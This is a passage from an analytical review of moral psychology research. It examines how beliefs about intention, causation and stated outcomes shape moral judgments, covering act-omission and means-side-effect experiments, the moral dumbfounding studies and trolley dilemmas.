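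Cushman and colleagues conclude that children first use intent to judge naughtiness, and that this later limits whom they want to punish. Ochoa and colleagues consider their results consistent with this, since their participants recognised intentions before using them to assign punishment. However, Ochoa and colleagues asked whether the character was trying to be nice or mean, which is closer to asking how children interpret the situation than whether they think the act is wrong. Nobes and colleagues found the opposite order. In their second experiment, children aged five and six relied on intention as much as adults did when assigning punishment, but less than adults did when rating how good or bad the character was. Cushman's and Nobes's teams used different stories and scales, so it isn't clear which kind of judgment changes first.

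### Harm that prevents an injury

In all these stories, the character who causes harm by accident is innocent. Jambon and Smetana studied what children think of someone who hurts a friend deliberately but for a good reason. They interviewed 76 children aged 5 to 11 about stories in which a friend is about to climb a ladder to a roof, shake another child out of a tall tree, or push the main character underwater in a pool. The main character asks the friend to stop, has no time to get help, and then hits the friend or calls them a hurtful name. The friend runs home crying, but nobody is injured. In a comparison story, the main character hurts a friend to get a turn on a swing.

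Children rated how wrong the act was from 0 (okay or good) to 2 (very bad). Their ratings of the harm that prevented an injury fell by about 0.17 points per year of age, or half a point between ages six and nine. Their ratings of the harm over the swing didn't change reliably with age. So older children weren't just more lenient about everything, as they would be if only their thresholds had changed.

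Forgetting the story is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers checked that each child knew what the main character had done and that the friend's plan had failed. Younger children were somewhat more likely to think that the main character was trying to hurt the friend, but this can't explain the whole trend either. The share of children who thought so fell by about 5 percentage points per year. Even if each child who stopped thinking so moved all the way from "very bad" to "okay", the average rating would fall by only 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 points per year. That leaves at least 0.07 of the 0.17 points, or about 40%, to explain in some other way. (This bound assumes that the interview detected changes in what children thought about the intention. A child who went from seeing a lot of malice to seeing a little might have given the same answer both times.)

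Jambon and Smetana also asked children whether the main character thought the act was all right. Older children were more likely to say yes, and children who said yes were more forgiving, even after accounting for their age and their beliefs about the intention. This could be a difference in construal, since what the character thinks is a fact about the character. But the interviewer asked this after the child had given a verdict, so children may have assumed that the character shared their opinion. If they had, we might expect the same link in the swing story, where Jambon and Smetana found none. However, most children condemned hurting someone over a swing, so their verdicts may have varied too little to reveal one.

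The children's reasons suggest that the balance between the two harms changes with age. Older children mentioned the harm done by the main character less often than younger children did, but all ages mentioned the harm the friend might have caused about equally often. So younger children seem to have noticed the danger, but may have given it less weight against the pain of a slap or an insult. They may also have pictured it as less serious. The stories implied that someone would probably get badly hurt, but the researchers didn't ask the children how likely or severe they thought the injury would have been.

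When the main character had used insults, older children also gave more reasons that explicitly weighed the harm against the injury it prevented, but this didn't happen with hitting. Yet leniency grew with age about as much for hitting as for insults, so children's verdicts can change even when they don't give such reasons more often.

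## Do beliefs about cause and intention explain why some harms seem worse?

People typically judge it worse for a doctor to give a dying patient a lethal injection than to deliberately withhold life-prolonging treatment, though both bring about a death. They also judge it worse to bomb civilians to break an enemy's will than to bomb a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. The first two cases differ in whether the doctor acts or omits to act, and the second two in whether the deaths are a means to a goal or a side effect. Philosophers have turned these distinctions into principles, the doctrine of doing and allowing and the doctrine of double effect. The law uses them too. In 1997, the US Supreme Court relied on the difference between killing and letting die when it upheld New York's ban on physician-assisted suicide, as Cushman and Greene describe in *The Philosopher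 in the Theater*.

People judge one case in each pair to be worse, although the same number of people die in both. Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, argue that this is because people interpret the cases differently, not because they give the same harm different weights. People see the doctor who gives the injection as more of a cause of the death, and the bomber who uses the deaths as intending them more.

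### The derived model and the basic model

Cushman and Young call this the *derived model*, because the moral pattern derives from *attributions*, judgments of cause and intention that people also make in non-moral situations. Suppose John rolls a ball towards some bowling pins, while Jane stands by and lets a ball roll into them. We may judge that John caused the pins to fall, and intended it, more than Jane did. If we replace the pins with a child, John will look morally worse than Jane, even if our only moral rule is that it's wrong to cause harm intentionally.

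In the *basic model*, moral judgment uses the distinctions directly, for example through a rule that causing harm as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. This is close to John Mikhail's theory of *moral grammar*, in which people unconsciously apply moral rules, much as they apply grammar rules they can't state.

Suppose people rate the doctor's causal responsibility at 6 points for giving the injection and 4 for withholding treatment, and each point makes the harm seem one point worse. The injection will then seem 2 points worse, as the derived model predicts. In the basic model, people might rate causal responsibility at 5 in both cases but add 2 points because the doctor acted. Both models are compatible with the construal thesis, since in the basic model everyone might add the same 2 points. But if the derived model is right, people can interpret two cases differently even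 when the stated facts about the harm are identical.

The models differ less on means and side effects than their names suggest. Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, quote Mikhail's version of double effect, which permits some otherwise prohibited acts only if the person doesn't directly intend the bad effects. Applying his rule therefore already requires judging what the person intended. Cushman and Young also note that the analysis of plans in his theory need not be specific to morality.

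### When disapproval changes the attributions

One way to test the derived model is to ask people how much each doctor caused the death. Spranca, Minsk and Baron ran a similar test in 1991. People who judged harmful acts to be worse than harmful omissions also tended to think the acts did more to cause the harm, and most of them gave this as their reason.

But disapproval can itself change people's beliefs about cause and intention, as in the biased information models. For example, people saw Alicke's speeding driver as more of a cause of the accident when he had cocaine to hide. Joshua Knobe found a similar effect on intention. In his story, a chief executive adopts a profitable manufacturing process that has a side effect on the environment. People were more willing to say that he caused the side effect intentionally when it was harmful than when it was beneficial.

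For this reason, the usual statistics for *mediation* are misleading here. They check whether a gap shrinks when we control for a possible explanation. If people report more causal responsibility because they disapprove, controlling for those reports can make the moral gap disappear even when beliefs about cause explain none of it.

### A rock in place of a climber

To solve this, Cushman and Young measured attributions in stories that give people nothing to disapprove of. In their first experiment, 20 people read moral dilemmas. In one, Ed is driving five sick people to hospital with a cord hanging out of his car. If he doesn't slow down, the cord will knock a climber off the road and down a cliff. In the matching story, the climber is already about to fall, and he could save himself by grabbing the cord if the driver, Jack, slowed down. Neither driver slows down.

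Another 20 people read versions in which a rock replaces the climber and the driver is trying to get to the theatre on time. Other pairs of stories contrasted harm used as a means with harm as a side effect, or harm through physical contact with harm without it. Each distinction had six pairs.

Participants rated cause and intention from 1 ("very much") to 7 ("not at all"). In the neutral stories, acts averaged 1.80 for cause and omissions averaged 3.79. For intention, means averaged 2.88 and side effects averaged 4.03. The table gives the gaps between averages like these. A positive number means people saw the act, the means or the contact as worse, more causal or more intended.

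| | Worse, moral stories | More causal, moral stories | More causal, neutral stories | More intended, moral stories | More intended, neutral stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act against omission | 0.84 | 1.93 | 1.99 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Means against side effect | 0.65 | 0.56 | −0.05 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| Contact against no contact | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.70 | −0.05 |

Participants found the behaviour in all the neutral stories about equally permissible, so disapproval can't explain why knocking a rock off a road seemed more causal to them than failing to stop its fall. The causal gap between acts and omissions was also just as large as in the moral stories. This is good evidence that people would see a causal difference between Ed and Jack even if they didn't think Ed had behaved worse.

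The other columns show how misleading the moral stories would have been on their own. Means and physical contact seemed more causal only when lives were at stake, and contact seemed more intentional only then. Cushman and Young infer that people's moral judgments had partly shaped their attributions. (Their text lists the intention gap between means and side effects both as significantly larger in the moral stories and as not significantly different. Going by the averages, the first of these was probably meant to be the gap between acts and omissions, which doubled.)

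Only 20 people read the neutral stories, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of contact there, but probably not one as large as in the moral stories. Judging from the test statistics, the true gap in the neutral stories is unlikely to be above about 0.36 for cause or 0.17 for intention.

### Taking away the harm or the intention

People might see acts as more causal than omissions without this affecting their moral judgments. To test this, Cushman and Young's second experiment removed either the harm or the intention to see whether the differences in moral judgment would disappear. They asked 500 people online to rate wrongness from 1 to 7 in four kinds of situation. In one, a burglar running from a policeman knocks over a barrel, which hits a bystander. In one version, he wants it to hit the bystander so that the policeman will stop to help. In another, he wants the policeman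 to dive out of the way, and hitting the bystander is a side effect. In the omission versions, he fails to stop the barrel from falling.

If people judge harmful acts to be worse than omissions because they think acts do more to cause the harm, that gap should shrink when an attempt fails and no harm occurs. If they judge harm used as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect because they think it is more intentional, that gap should disappear in accidents. In the table, positive numbers mean that people judged the act or the means to be worse.

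| | Intended harm that occurs | Accident | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act minus omission | 0.17 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Means minus side effect | 0.31 | −0.39 | 0.67 |

The gaps changed in the predicted directions, but they were small, and some reversed instead of disappearing. People judged acts to be worse than omissions when the harm occurred, but after failed attempts they judged omissions to be worse, and by a larger margin. The derived model doesn't explain this reversal or the similar one for accidental side effects. Cushman and Young suggest that the gaps for intended harm were small because the characters acted selfishly, so people condemned them harshly in every version.

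The statistical support is also mixed. The size of each gap depended on whether the harm was intended and occurred, was accidental, or was only attempted. But the test of whether the two gaps followed different patterns fell just short of significance, at p = 0.066. It became significant only when Cushman and Young left out the intended harms that occurred, for which they hadn't predicted opposite effects.

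A supporter of the basic model could also accept these results. A burglar who hits a bystander by accident isn't using him as a means, so a rule about harmful means doesn't apply. A rule that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions doesn't apply when nobody gets hurt. The experiment is evidence that cause and intention matter, but weaker evidence that acts seem worse *because* they seem more causal.

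### A larger gap for punishment than for wrongness

The third experiment relied on Cushman's finding that the harm someone causes matters more to judgments of punishment than to judgments of wrongness. If acts seem worse than omissions because they seem more causal, the difference between the two should be larger for punishment. About 600 people rated either punishment or wrongness in the moral stories from the first experiment.

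| Gap in ratings | Punishment | Wrongness |
|---|---|---|
| Act against omission | 1.34 | 0.97 |
| Means against side effect | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Contact against no contact | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The act-omission gap was larger for punishment in all six pairs of stories. The means and contact gaps didn't differ reliably between the questions, which fits the finding that neither factor makes a neutral event seem more causal.

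I think this is better evidence for the derived model than the second experiment, because a simple rule against harmful acts gives no reason to expect a larger gap for punishment. But the act-omission gap was already the largest, so it could have grown most if the punishment question just magnified every difference. Cushman and Young reply that the gap between means and side effects didn't grow at all. The contact gap supports this reply less well, because it was 27% larger for punishment, not far from the 38% for acts and omissions, although the 27% increase could easily be due to chance.

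Cushman and Young acknowledge that American law could also explain the result. The law punishes harmful acts more often than harmful omissions, and participants may have been following it when they assigned punishment.

The gap in wrongness between acts and omissions is another problem for the causal explanation. In Cushman's welding experiment, the outcome explained only 3% of the variation in wrongness ratings, so if acts seemed worse only because they caused more of the harm, people should have rated acts and omissions about equally wrong. But the gap in wrongness ratings was 72% as large as the gap for punishment. Intention may explain some of this gap, since acts also seemed more intentional in the neutral stories. The rest could come from a direct rule, which would make both models partly right.

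### What physical contact leaves unexplained

People judged harm by physical contact to be worse, but contact didn't make neutral events seem more causal or more intended. So the derived model, as Cushman and Young tested it, doesn't explain the effect of contact. They suggest that harming someone by direct contact provokes a stronger emotional reaction. Contact may also change parts of people's interpretation that the study didn't ask about, such as how much the victim seems to suffer or how callous the agent seems.

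People are often reluctant to defend this distinction. Cushman and Greene quote a participant who noticed that pushing a man had seemed worse than pulling a line to drop him, then found that hard to justify. Two people could agree about everything that happened and still reach different verdicts if one keeps the distinction and the other drops it on reflection.

Physical contact also makes it hard to say how much the difference between means and side effects matters. In the best-known pair of cases, an empty runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, you can push a large man off a bridge so that his body stops it. In one study that Feltz and May mention, 85% of people thought that diverting the trolley was permissible, but only 12% thought so about pushing the man. However, pushing him both uses his death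 as a means and requires physical contact, while diverting the trolley does neither.

Other versions remove the contact. The side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits a large man on the loop, so he is a means to saving them. In the comparison case, a boulder behind him would have stopped the trolley anyway, so his death is a side effect. Mikhail found that 62% approved when the death was a side effect and 48% when it was a means. Marc Hauser and colleagues found 72% and 56%. In two later studies, approval was the same for both cases, at 89% in one study and 77% in the other.

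Feltz and May combined 101 studies, including Cushman and Young's, with 24,058 participants in total. When each person rated only means or only side effects on a scale, the gap between the two sets of ratings was 0.99 standard deviations if the harmful means involved contact and 0.41 if it didn't. When the same people rated both, the gap was 0.71 with contact and 0.24 without. For yes-or-no judgments, Feltz and May report that contact raised the odds ratio from about 2 to about 19, where 1 would mean no difference. However, the estimate behind the 19 lies outside its own confidence interval. The middle of that interval corresponds to an odds ratio of about 7, which is still a large effect.

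So the distinction between means and side effects seems to matter even without contact, but much less. Feltz and May consider the possibility that contact only helps people notice that the victim is being used. If so, contact would affect judgments by changing how people interpret the situation. But Cushman and Young's participants saw means as more intended than side effects in neutral stories that Feltz and May classified as involving no contact, so people can notice at least part of the difference without it. Another explanation is that people react to the combination of contact and using someone as a means because it resembles typical violence. That is harder to reconcile with experiments in which the means was property damage or a financial loss, though Feltz and May had too few of these to test the idea.

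### Why acts seem more causal

*A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment* (Henne, Niemi and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people see acts as more causal than omissions, using a much larger sample. In one story, Ned's motorboat starts only if the motor is in the lock position. He either puts it there or finds it there and leaves it. The 806 participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the boat started *because* of what Ned did or didn't do. Agreement averaged 6.25 for acts and 5.75 for omissions. This supports Cushman and Young's finding, though the gap was much smaller than theirs. Cushman and Young's participants read both versions of each story, which may have made the contrast more obvious.

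Henne and colleagues propose that acts seem more causal than omissions because we more readily imagine someone not doing what they did than doing something they left undone, rather than because acts transfer force to the outcome. Suppose Ned moves a motor into position and the boat starts. If he hadn't moved it, the boat wouldn't have started, and on their account, imagining this makes his act seem more causal.

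The two explanations make different predictions when something else would have produced the outcome anyway. In another version, the boat starts if either the motor is in the lock position or the gear is in neutral, and the gear is already in neutral. If we imagine Ned not moving the motor, the boat still starts, so his act should now seem less causal. Another 806 people rated acts as less causal (2.72) than omissions (4.11), and a third experiment with 1,695 people and new stories found the same reversal. This counts against the force explanation. But Henne and colleagues also asked people how relevant the alternatives seemed, and the answers didn't explain the difference in causal ratings, so how the effect works is still uncertain.

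The reversal suggests a good test of the derived model. Suppose a patient will die if either of two oxygen valves is shut, and one is already shut. In one version, a nurse who wants the patient dead shuts the second valve. In the other, she finds it already shut and leaves it. If moral judgments follow causal attributions, leaving the valve shut should seem worse than shutting it. If people apply a direct rule against harmful acts, shutting it should seem worse. Henne and colleagues expect that moral judgments could reverse in cases like this but didn't test it. A researcher would also have to measure how much the nurse seems to intend the death in each version, since shutting a valve may look more deliberate.

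Willemsen and Reuter (2016) doubt that beliefs about cause explain any of the moral difference between acts and omissions. They argue that earlier studies compared acts and omissions that broke different rules. For instance, the rule against pushing someone into a river may be stricter than the rule about rescuing a stranger who has fallen in. When they made the rules equivalent, acts no longer seemed worse than omissions, even when the person foresaw and intended the harm.

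This is a serious objection if omissions still seem less causal when the rules are equivalent. But that difference may disappear, because people tend to pick out morally bad events as causes, as Henne and colleagues note. Someone who breaks a strict duty to help may seem more of a cause of the harm than a bystander who had no such duty. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need to vary the rules and measure both causal and moral judgments.

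### Rules that people state afterwards

When Cushman, Young and Hauser asked people in 2006 to justify their moral judgments, a large majority cited the difference between acts and omissions. This seems to support the basic model, but people may have worked out the rule from their own judgments.

An experiment reported by Cushman and Greene suggests that people can endorse a principle because it fits judgments they have already made. About 280 people with advanced degrees in philosophy judged a case like diverting the trolley and a case like pushing the man, in one order or the other. Those who saw the diversion first were about 30% more likely to endorse the doctrine of double effect afterward. If the doctrine had produced their judgments, their endorsement of it shouldn't have depended so much on the order of the cases.

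Cushman and Greene also describe a brain-imaging study of acts and omissions. A region used to deliberately apply abstract rules was more active when participants judged harmful omissions. Activity was highest in people who condemned the omissions. If participants had been applying a rule that excuses omissions, it should have been highest in those who excused them most. Condemning an omission therefore seems to take extra thought, perhaps because people have to work out that the death depended on the doctor's decision. They may then see the doctor as more of a cause, or may just decide that not directly causing the death is no excuse.

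### Do people who disagree about omissions see different causes?

Cushman and Young mostly compared average judgments of two cases, which leaves open why one person thinks an omission is as bad as an act while another doesn't. Causal beliefs may be part of the reason, since Spranca and colleagues found that people who saw a larger causal difference also tended to see a larger moral one. But their stories were all about harmful behaviour, so people's moral judgments could have influenced their causal ones.

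A replication of their work has the same problem. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, told 313 Americans about John, a tennis player who knows that his opponent in a final is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. John either recommends the dressing or says nothing while his opponent orders it. Participants also read about an eyewitness who either lies to the police or stays silent. Each person read only one version of each story. Those who read about an act judged it more immoral than others judged the omission, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the eyewitness story.

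Participants also saw the acts as more intentional, by 0.28 and 0.58 standard deviations, and rated them 0.21 to 0.27 higher on a "causality" question. However, that question was whether John *understood* that his behaviour would affect his opponent, so it measured foresight more than cause.

The correlations roughly indicate how much these ratings could explain. Immorality ratings correlated at most 0.40 with ratings of "causality" and 0.27 with ratings of intention. Even if we multiply each correlation by the largest gap from either story, the two ratings account for about 0.27 × 0.40 + 0.58 × 0.27 = 0.26 standard deviations, or a little over half of the moral gap. The true share could be higher if the ratings were noisy, or lower if disapproval influenced them.

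A better test would give the same people both the rock stories and the climber stories. If people disagree morally because they see the causes differently, someone who sees Ed and Jack as nearly equal causes when a rock falls should also judge them nearly alike when a climber falls. If people who agree about the rock still disagree about the climber, something else must explain it, such as how much weight they give to causing a death. Cushman and Young couldn't make this comparison in their first experiment because each participant read only one kind of story.

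## Do people accept the facts a test scenario states?

Stipulating the facts of a case tests the construal thesis only if Anna and Ben accept them, and readers often doubt the facts they are given. Suppose a story states that a spanking did the boy no harm. If Ben believes this but Anna privately thinks the boy will remember the spanking for years, they are judging different acts even though they read the same words.

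Psychologists have encountered this problem mainly in studies of offensive but supposedly harmless acts and of dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several.

### Offensive acts that hurt nobody

Shweder drew part of his case against Turiel's theory from the Indian town of Bhubaneswar, where people think it is wrong for a widow to eat fish. Turiel and two colleagues objected that people there believe fish stimulates a widow's sexual appetite, and that she will then act on it and offend her late husband's spirit.

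Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tried to address this objection by asking each participant whether anyone in the stories was hurt. They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, prosperous Porto Alegre and poorer Recife. Half were children aged 10 to 12 and half were adults aged 19 to 26, with each city's sample split evenly between richer and poorer backgrounds. In the stories, a woman cuts up her old flag to clean the bathroom, a family eats its dead dog, a son breaks a deathbed promise to visit his mother's grave, and a brother and sister secretly kiss on the mouth. Adults also heard about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it.

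The interviewer asked whether anyone was hurt and whether seeing the act would bother the participant. The interviewer also measured moral condemnation by asking whether the person who did it should be stopped or punished, and whether it would be all right for another country to have this custom.

Adults mentioned some possible harm in 38% of cases, though usually only to the person who did the act, such as guilt or illness. Haidt and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using only cases where the participant said that nobody was hurt and that the act would bother them. Each cell gives the percentage of adults' answers that condemned the act, first for all cases and then for this subset.

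| Adults | Should be stopped or punished | Wrong in any country |
|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 63 / 65 | 70 / 76 |
| Recife, university students | 35 / 47 | 26 / 33 |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 57 / 60 | 64 / 79 |
| Porto Alegre, university students | 34 / 41 | 29 / 28 |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 63 / 78 | 63 / 60 |
| Philadelphia, university students | 19 / 16 | 14 / 10 |

In Philadelphia, when participants saw no victim and disliked the act, poorer adults wanted to stop or punish it in 78% of cases and students in 16%. This 62-point gap is larger than the 44-point gap across all cases. If the participants meant what they said about harm, a difference in perceived harm can't explain the larger gap.

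Other differences in how people interpreted the stories might explain the gap. Poorer adults in each city justified their judgments by appealing to respect, duty or authority in about 30% of cases, compared with 11% for the Philadelphia students. "She showed disrespect for her country" could simply describe what happened in the flag story, since a student might agree with it and still think the woman had a right to cut up her flag. The interviewers didn't ask everyone whether the act was disrespectful, so the gap could come from whether people saw it that way or from how much respect mattered to them.

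Haidt and colleagues also conclude that in most groups, people's moral judgments matched their feelings more closely than their perceptions of harm. In seven of the 12 groups (all the poorer ones and the richer children of Recife), whether an act bothered people matched whether they called it wrong in any country in 70% of cases, while whether they saw harm in it matched in 56%. Among the university students and the richer Philadelphia children, the figures were 55% for being bothered and 66% for seeing harm.

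This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two answers can often match simply because both are common. In about 76% of cases, the seven groups said the acts would be wrong in any country. They were bothered in roughly 67% of cases and saw harm in roughly 40% (using the average for all children where the paper gives no figure for a group). If the answers were unrelated, being bothered would still match condemnation in about 59% of cases, and seeing harm would match it in about 45%. This 14-point difference is as large as the observed one. The table is better evidence that something besides perceived harm affects condemnation, but it doesn't show that feelings do.

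### Condemning without a reason

Some participants struggled to justify judgments they felt sure of. One child said the woman in the flag story was wrong because the flag might clog the drain. Haidt and two other colleagues studied this in 2000 by interviewing 31 students at the University of Virginia, as Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) describe in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*. One story was much like the incest story Eyal and colleagues later used, in which a brother and sister take precautions and keep it secret, except that these siblings, Julie and Mark, also feel closer afterwards. Only 20% of the students said this was okay. The interviewer then argued with those who disapproved, reminding them that nobody had been harmed, but by the end only 32% said it was okay. Many of the others admitted they couldn't explain their verdict. Haidt's team called this *moral dumbfounding*, "the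 stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons".

Dumbfounding would be a serious problem for the construal thesis if these students really accepted that nobody was harmed. They would then share that part of their construal with the students who approved, and could point to nothing else that explained the disagreement.

Royzman and colleagues first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students found it quite believable that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that they would never do it again (37), that their relationship wouldn't suffer (25), or that there would be no bad consequences for them or people close to them (20). Every student rated at least one of these at 40 or below. Nobody had asked the students for a moral judgment, so they had no stated verdict to defend, though some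 may have disapproved silently.

In a second study, the researchers interviewed 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. The interviewer told 19 of these that it was a given that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none changed their verdict. The disapproving students cited an average of 2.0 reasons at first and 0.3 at the end. Fifteen of them endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which counts as dumbfounding by the original standards.

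But when the interviewer asked what they actually believed, all 21 still expected bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them. The interview had changed their stated reasons much more than their beliefs. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have withdrawn their reasons about harm. Most said they had felt pressured or thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

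This undermines dumbfounding but doesn't establish the construal thesis. Five of the seven students who approved also expected some bad consequences, so people who gave the same answer about consequences still reached opposite verdicts. But they may have expected different amounts of harm. Six of the seven who approved could believe that the siblings' relationship would be fine, compared with two of the 21 who disapproved.

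The story also describes only the good outcome, and someone can accept that outcome and still think the siblings took a terrible risk. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something dangerous. Before the interviewer argued with them, 12 of the 21 gave as a reason that the sex *could have* harmed Julie and Mark emotionally. A person's construal includes how likely each outcome was, so a harmless ending doesn't make everyone's construal the same.

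### What believers think

In their third study, Royzman and colleagues asked 53 students for a verdict and, four weeks later, asked them what they believed about harm. This time, 68% disapproved. Students who couldn't believe that the relationship would be unaffected were much more likely to have disapproved.

The researchers then looked for students who had no reason left to disapprove. Fourteen believed that the relationship would be fine, that there would be no bad consequences, and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these students had still disapproved. When an interviewer showed them that their answers were inconsistent or asked them to reconsider, one changed her verdict and one gave up the principle about harm. A third said he had meant only that society disapproves. The fourth admitted the inconsistency but kept all his answers. The researchers count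 him as the only case of dumbfounding among the 53 students, a rate of 1.9%, which they note isn't significantly above zero.

A test of the construal thesis should include more people than the group of 14. Someone who believes that nobody was harmed but thinks incest is wrong anyway has a reason, so she isn't dumbfounded. But if she and a student who approves construe the rest of the story the same way, the thesis rules out their disagreement. The study's percentages imply that at most 17 students believed there would be no bad consequences, so the group of 14 left out at most three such people. Therefore, between 24% and 41% of the students who accepted the story as harmless must have disapproved at first, compared with more than 80% of the others.

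So disapproval is much less common among people who believe the stated facts, but it doesn't disappear. After the interviews, two of the 14 still disapproved, one of them now on principle. With so few people, the true share could be from about 2% to 43%. More conservative students also judged more harshly, even after the researchers adjusted for beliefs about harm and for the principle about norms. These students may weigh the same considerations differently, but the gap could also remain because crude yes-or-no questions measured beliefs about harm poorly.

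People who seem to object to breaking a norm in itself may also be relying on beliefs about the norm's effects. Among students who thought that breaking a norm is inherently wrong, about 71% of explanations appealed to bad consequences in general. Two students could agree that Julie and Mark hurt nobody but disagree about what would happen if people stopped respecting the incest taboo.

The psychologist Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied that Royzman's team had been too quick to count participants as having a reason. Someone who endorses a statement about harm when a researcher offers it may be defending a judgment that wasn't based on harm. McHugh's team therefore counted an endorsed reason only if participants had also mentioned it themselves, and in later studies only if they applied it consistently to other cases. Few participants met this standard for reasons about harm, and some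 dumbfounding remained.

People can judge an act by the harm they expect without being able to state a consistent principle about harm. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* report Haidt and Bjorklund's finding that a second mental task made people more dumbfounded, or less able to give reasons for their verdicts, without changing the verdicts. The notes also cite further evidence from McHugh and colleagues that such tasks affect dumbfounding. The verdicts may not have depended on the missing reasons, or distracted people may just find it harder to put their reasons into words.

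### Do readers believe that five people will live?

Dilemmas about sacrifice, such as the trolley cases, also state their outcomes. In *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues (2018) found across seven studies with 968 participants that people's own sense of what would happen overrode explicitly stated outcomes.

Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, asked people to estimate how likely the stated outcomes were. In their second study, 401 people read one of two stories. In the car story, you are driving a truck towards a car with five people in it. You can hit the car, which will fall off a cliff, or swerve and kill a bystander. In the hostage story, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless you push a man called James over a cliff. The text stated who "will die" and who "will not die" in each case. The regression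 results imply the following average estimates.

| Estimated probability | Car | Hostage |
|---|---|---|
| The five survive if you kill one | 74% | 40% |
| The one dies if you kill him | 80% | 86% |
| The five die if you don't | 74% | 68% |
| The one survives if you don't | 62% | 40% |

Participants evidently didn't trust the gangster to keep his word. When they had to choose between the two actions, 70–77% thought it morally better to kill one person in the car story, compared with 39–43% in the hostage story. People who thought that killing was more likely to save the five were also more likely to favour it. The difference between the stories was no longer statistically reliable after Shou and Song adjusted for the four estimates, although it had remained in their first study, with 112 people.

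The participants might have chosen first and then adjusted their estimates to fit. To check this, Shou and Song gave some of them a third option, in which nobody would die. About 90% chose it. These participants had no need to defend killing or refusing to kill, yet they gave similar estimates. This makes self-justification less likely, although a dislike of pushing people off cliffs could still have made participants pessimistic about the results.

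Shou and Song also report that almost everyone who refused to kill had given killing the higher expected value, but the formulas in the paper contain an error. The expected number of survivors is the one person's chance of surviving plus five times the five people's chance. The paper subtracts the chance that the supposed victims survive when it should add it. If the finding were sound, it would be strong evidence that something besides the outcomes mattered to the people who refused.

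For the hostage story, the printed formulas give about 1.9 for pushing James and −1.2 for refusing. A correct calculation gives 5 × 0.40 + 0.14 = 2.1 expected survivors if you push him and 0.40 + 5 × 0.32 = 2.0 if you refuse. On average, participants expected pushing James to make almost no difference to the number of deaths, so someone who cared only about that number could reasonably have refused.

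A larger study gives better evidence of a residual. In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020) asked 84 people for verdicts and estimates in 18 dilemmas. Only 14% of the estimates put the five's chance of surviving after the sacrifice at 100%. The survivor figures in this table are calculated from the average estimates for four of the dilemmas.

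| Sacrifice | Expected survivors if you do it | Expected survivors if you don't | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting a trolley towards one person | 4.4 | 1.9 | 55% |
| Smothering a crying baby to hide from soldiers | 3.6 | 1.4 | 62% |
| Killing one person for organs | 3.6 | 2.1 | 23% |
| Pushing a man in front of a trolley | 3.6 | 2.1 | 24% |

Doubts about the outcome seem to explain part of why people judge diverting the trolley differently from pushing the man. Participants expected diverting the trolley to save 2.5 more people than doing nothing, and pushing the man to save only 1.4 more. That is still a clear advantage over doing nothing, yet three-quarters of the participants thought it better not to push.

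Even when participants gave the same estimates for two dilemmas, their odds of choosing the sacrifice were about 3.5 times higher if it didn't involve direct, personal harm such as pushing someone. This remaining difference is between dilemmas rather than between people, so it could come from features that everyone interprets and weighs in the same way. For instance, everyone may see the man on the bridge as more directly used.

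Shou and colleagues' model also included a constant for each participant, and these constants varied a lot. Given the same estimates, someone whose constant was one standard deviation above average had at least three times the average participant's odds of choosing the sacrifice. This looks like a difference in thresholds, but it could also come from noise in the estimates or from unmeasured beliefs about cause and intention.

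People also seemed to give the same risk different weights. Those who endorsed consequentialist ethics, which judges an act only by its results, responded more strongly to the chance that the five would die. This isn't strong evidence, because the researchers tested about 20 such interactions and would expect one false positive among them.

Stronger wording may help people accept the stated outcome. In a second study, half of the 272 participants read that the outcomes "will" happen, and the other half read that they had a "100% chance" of happening. The percentage choosing the sacrifice rose from 36% with the first wording to 43% with the second for pushing the man, from 78% to 82% for diverting the trolley, and from 71% to 81% for a dilemma about a lifeboat. Most people still refused to push the man. They may have doubted the outcome despite the stronger wording, but the researchers didn't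 ask for their estimates this time.

### When doubt looks like indifference to consequences

Some psychologists try to infer how much consequences matter to a person from that person's verdicts alone. In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski adapted a method called *process dissociation* for this purpose. They compared dilemmas in which a harmful act prevents something worse with matching dilemmas in which it doesn't. For example, breaking a stranger's arm might save five lives in one story and five suitcases in the other.

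The method assumes that consequences settle a participant's verdict with probability U. In those cases, the participant accepts breaking the arm to save lives and rejects it to save suitcases. When consequences don't settle the verdict, the participant rejects the harm in either story with probability D, for aversion to causing harm. This gives two equations:

- rejects the harm that saves lives = (1 − U) × D
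- rejects the harm that saves suitcases = U + (1 − U) × D

If Ben rejects 40% of the harms that save lives and 80% of those that save suitcases, then U is the difference, 0.4, and D is 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67. Now suppose he starts to doubt whether breaking the arm will save anyone, and rejects 50% of the harms that supposedly save lives. U falls to 0.3 and D rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.7 = 0.71. Although only his expectations have changed, he seems to care less about consequences and more about not causing harm.

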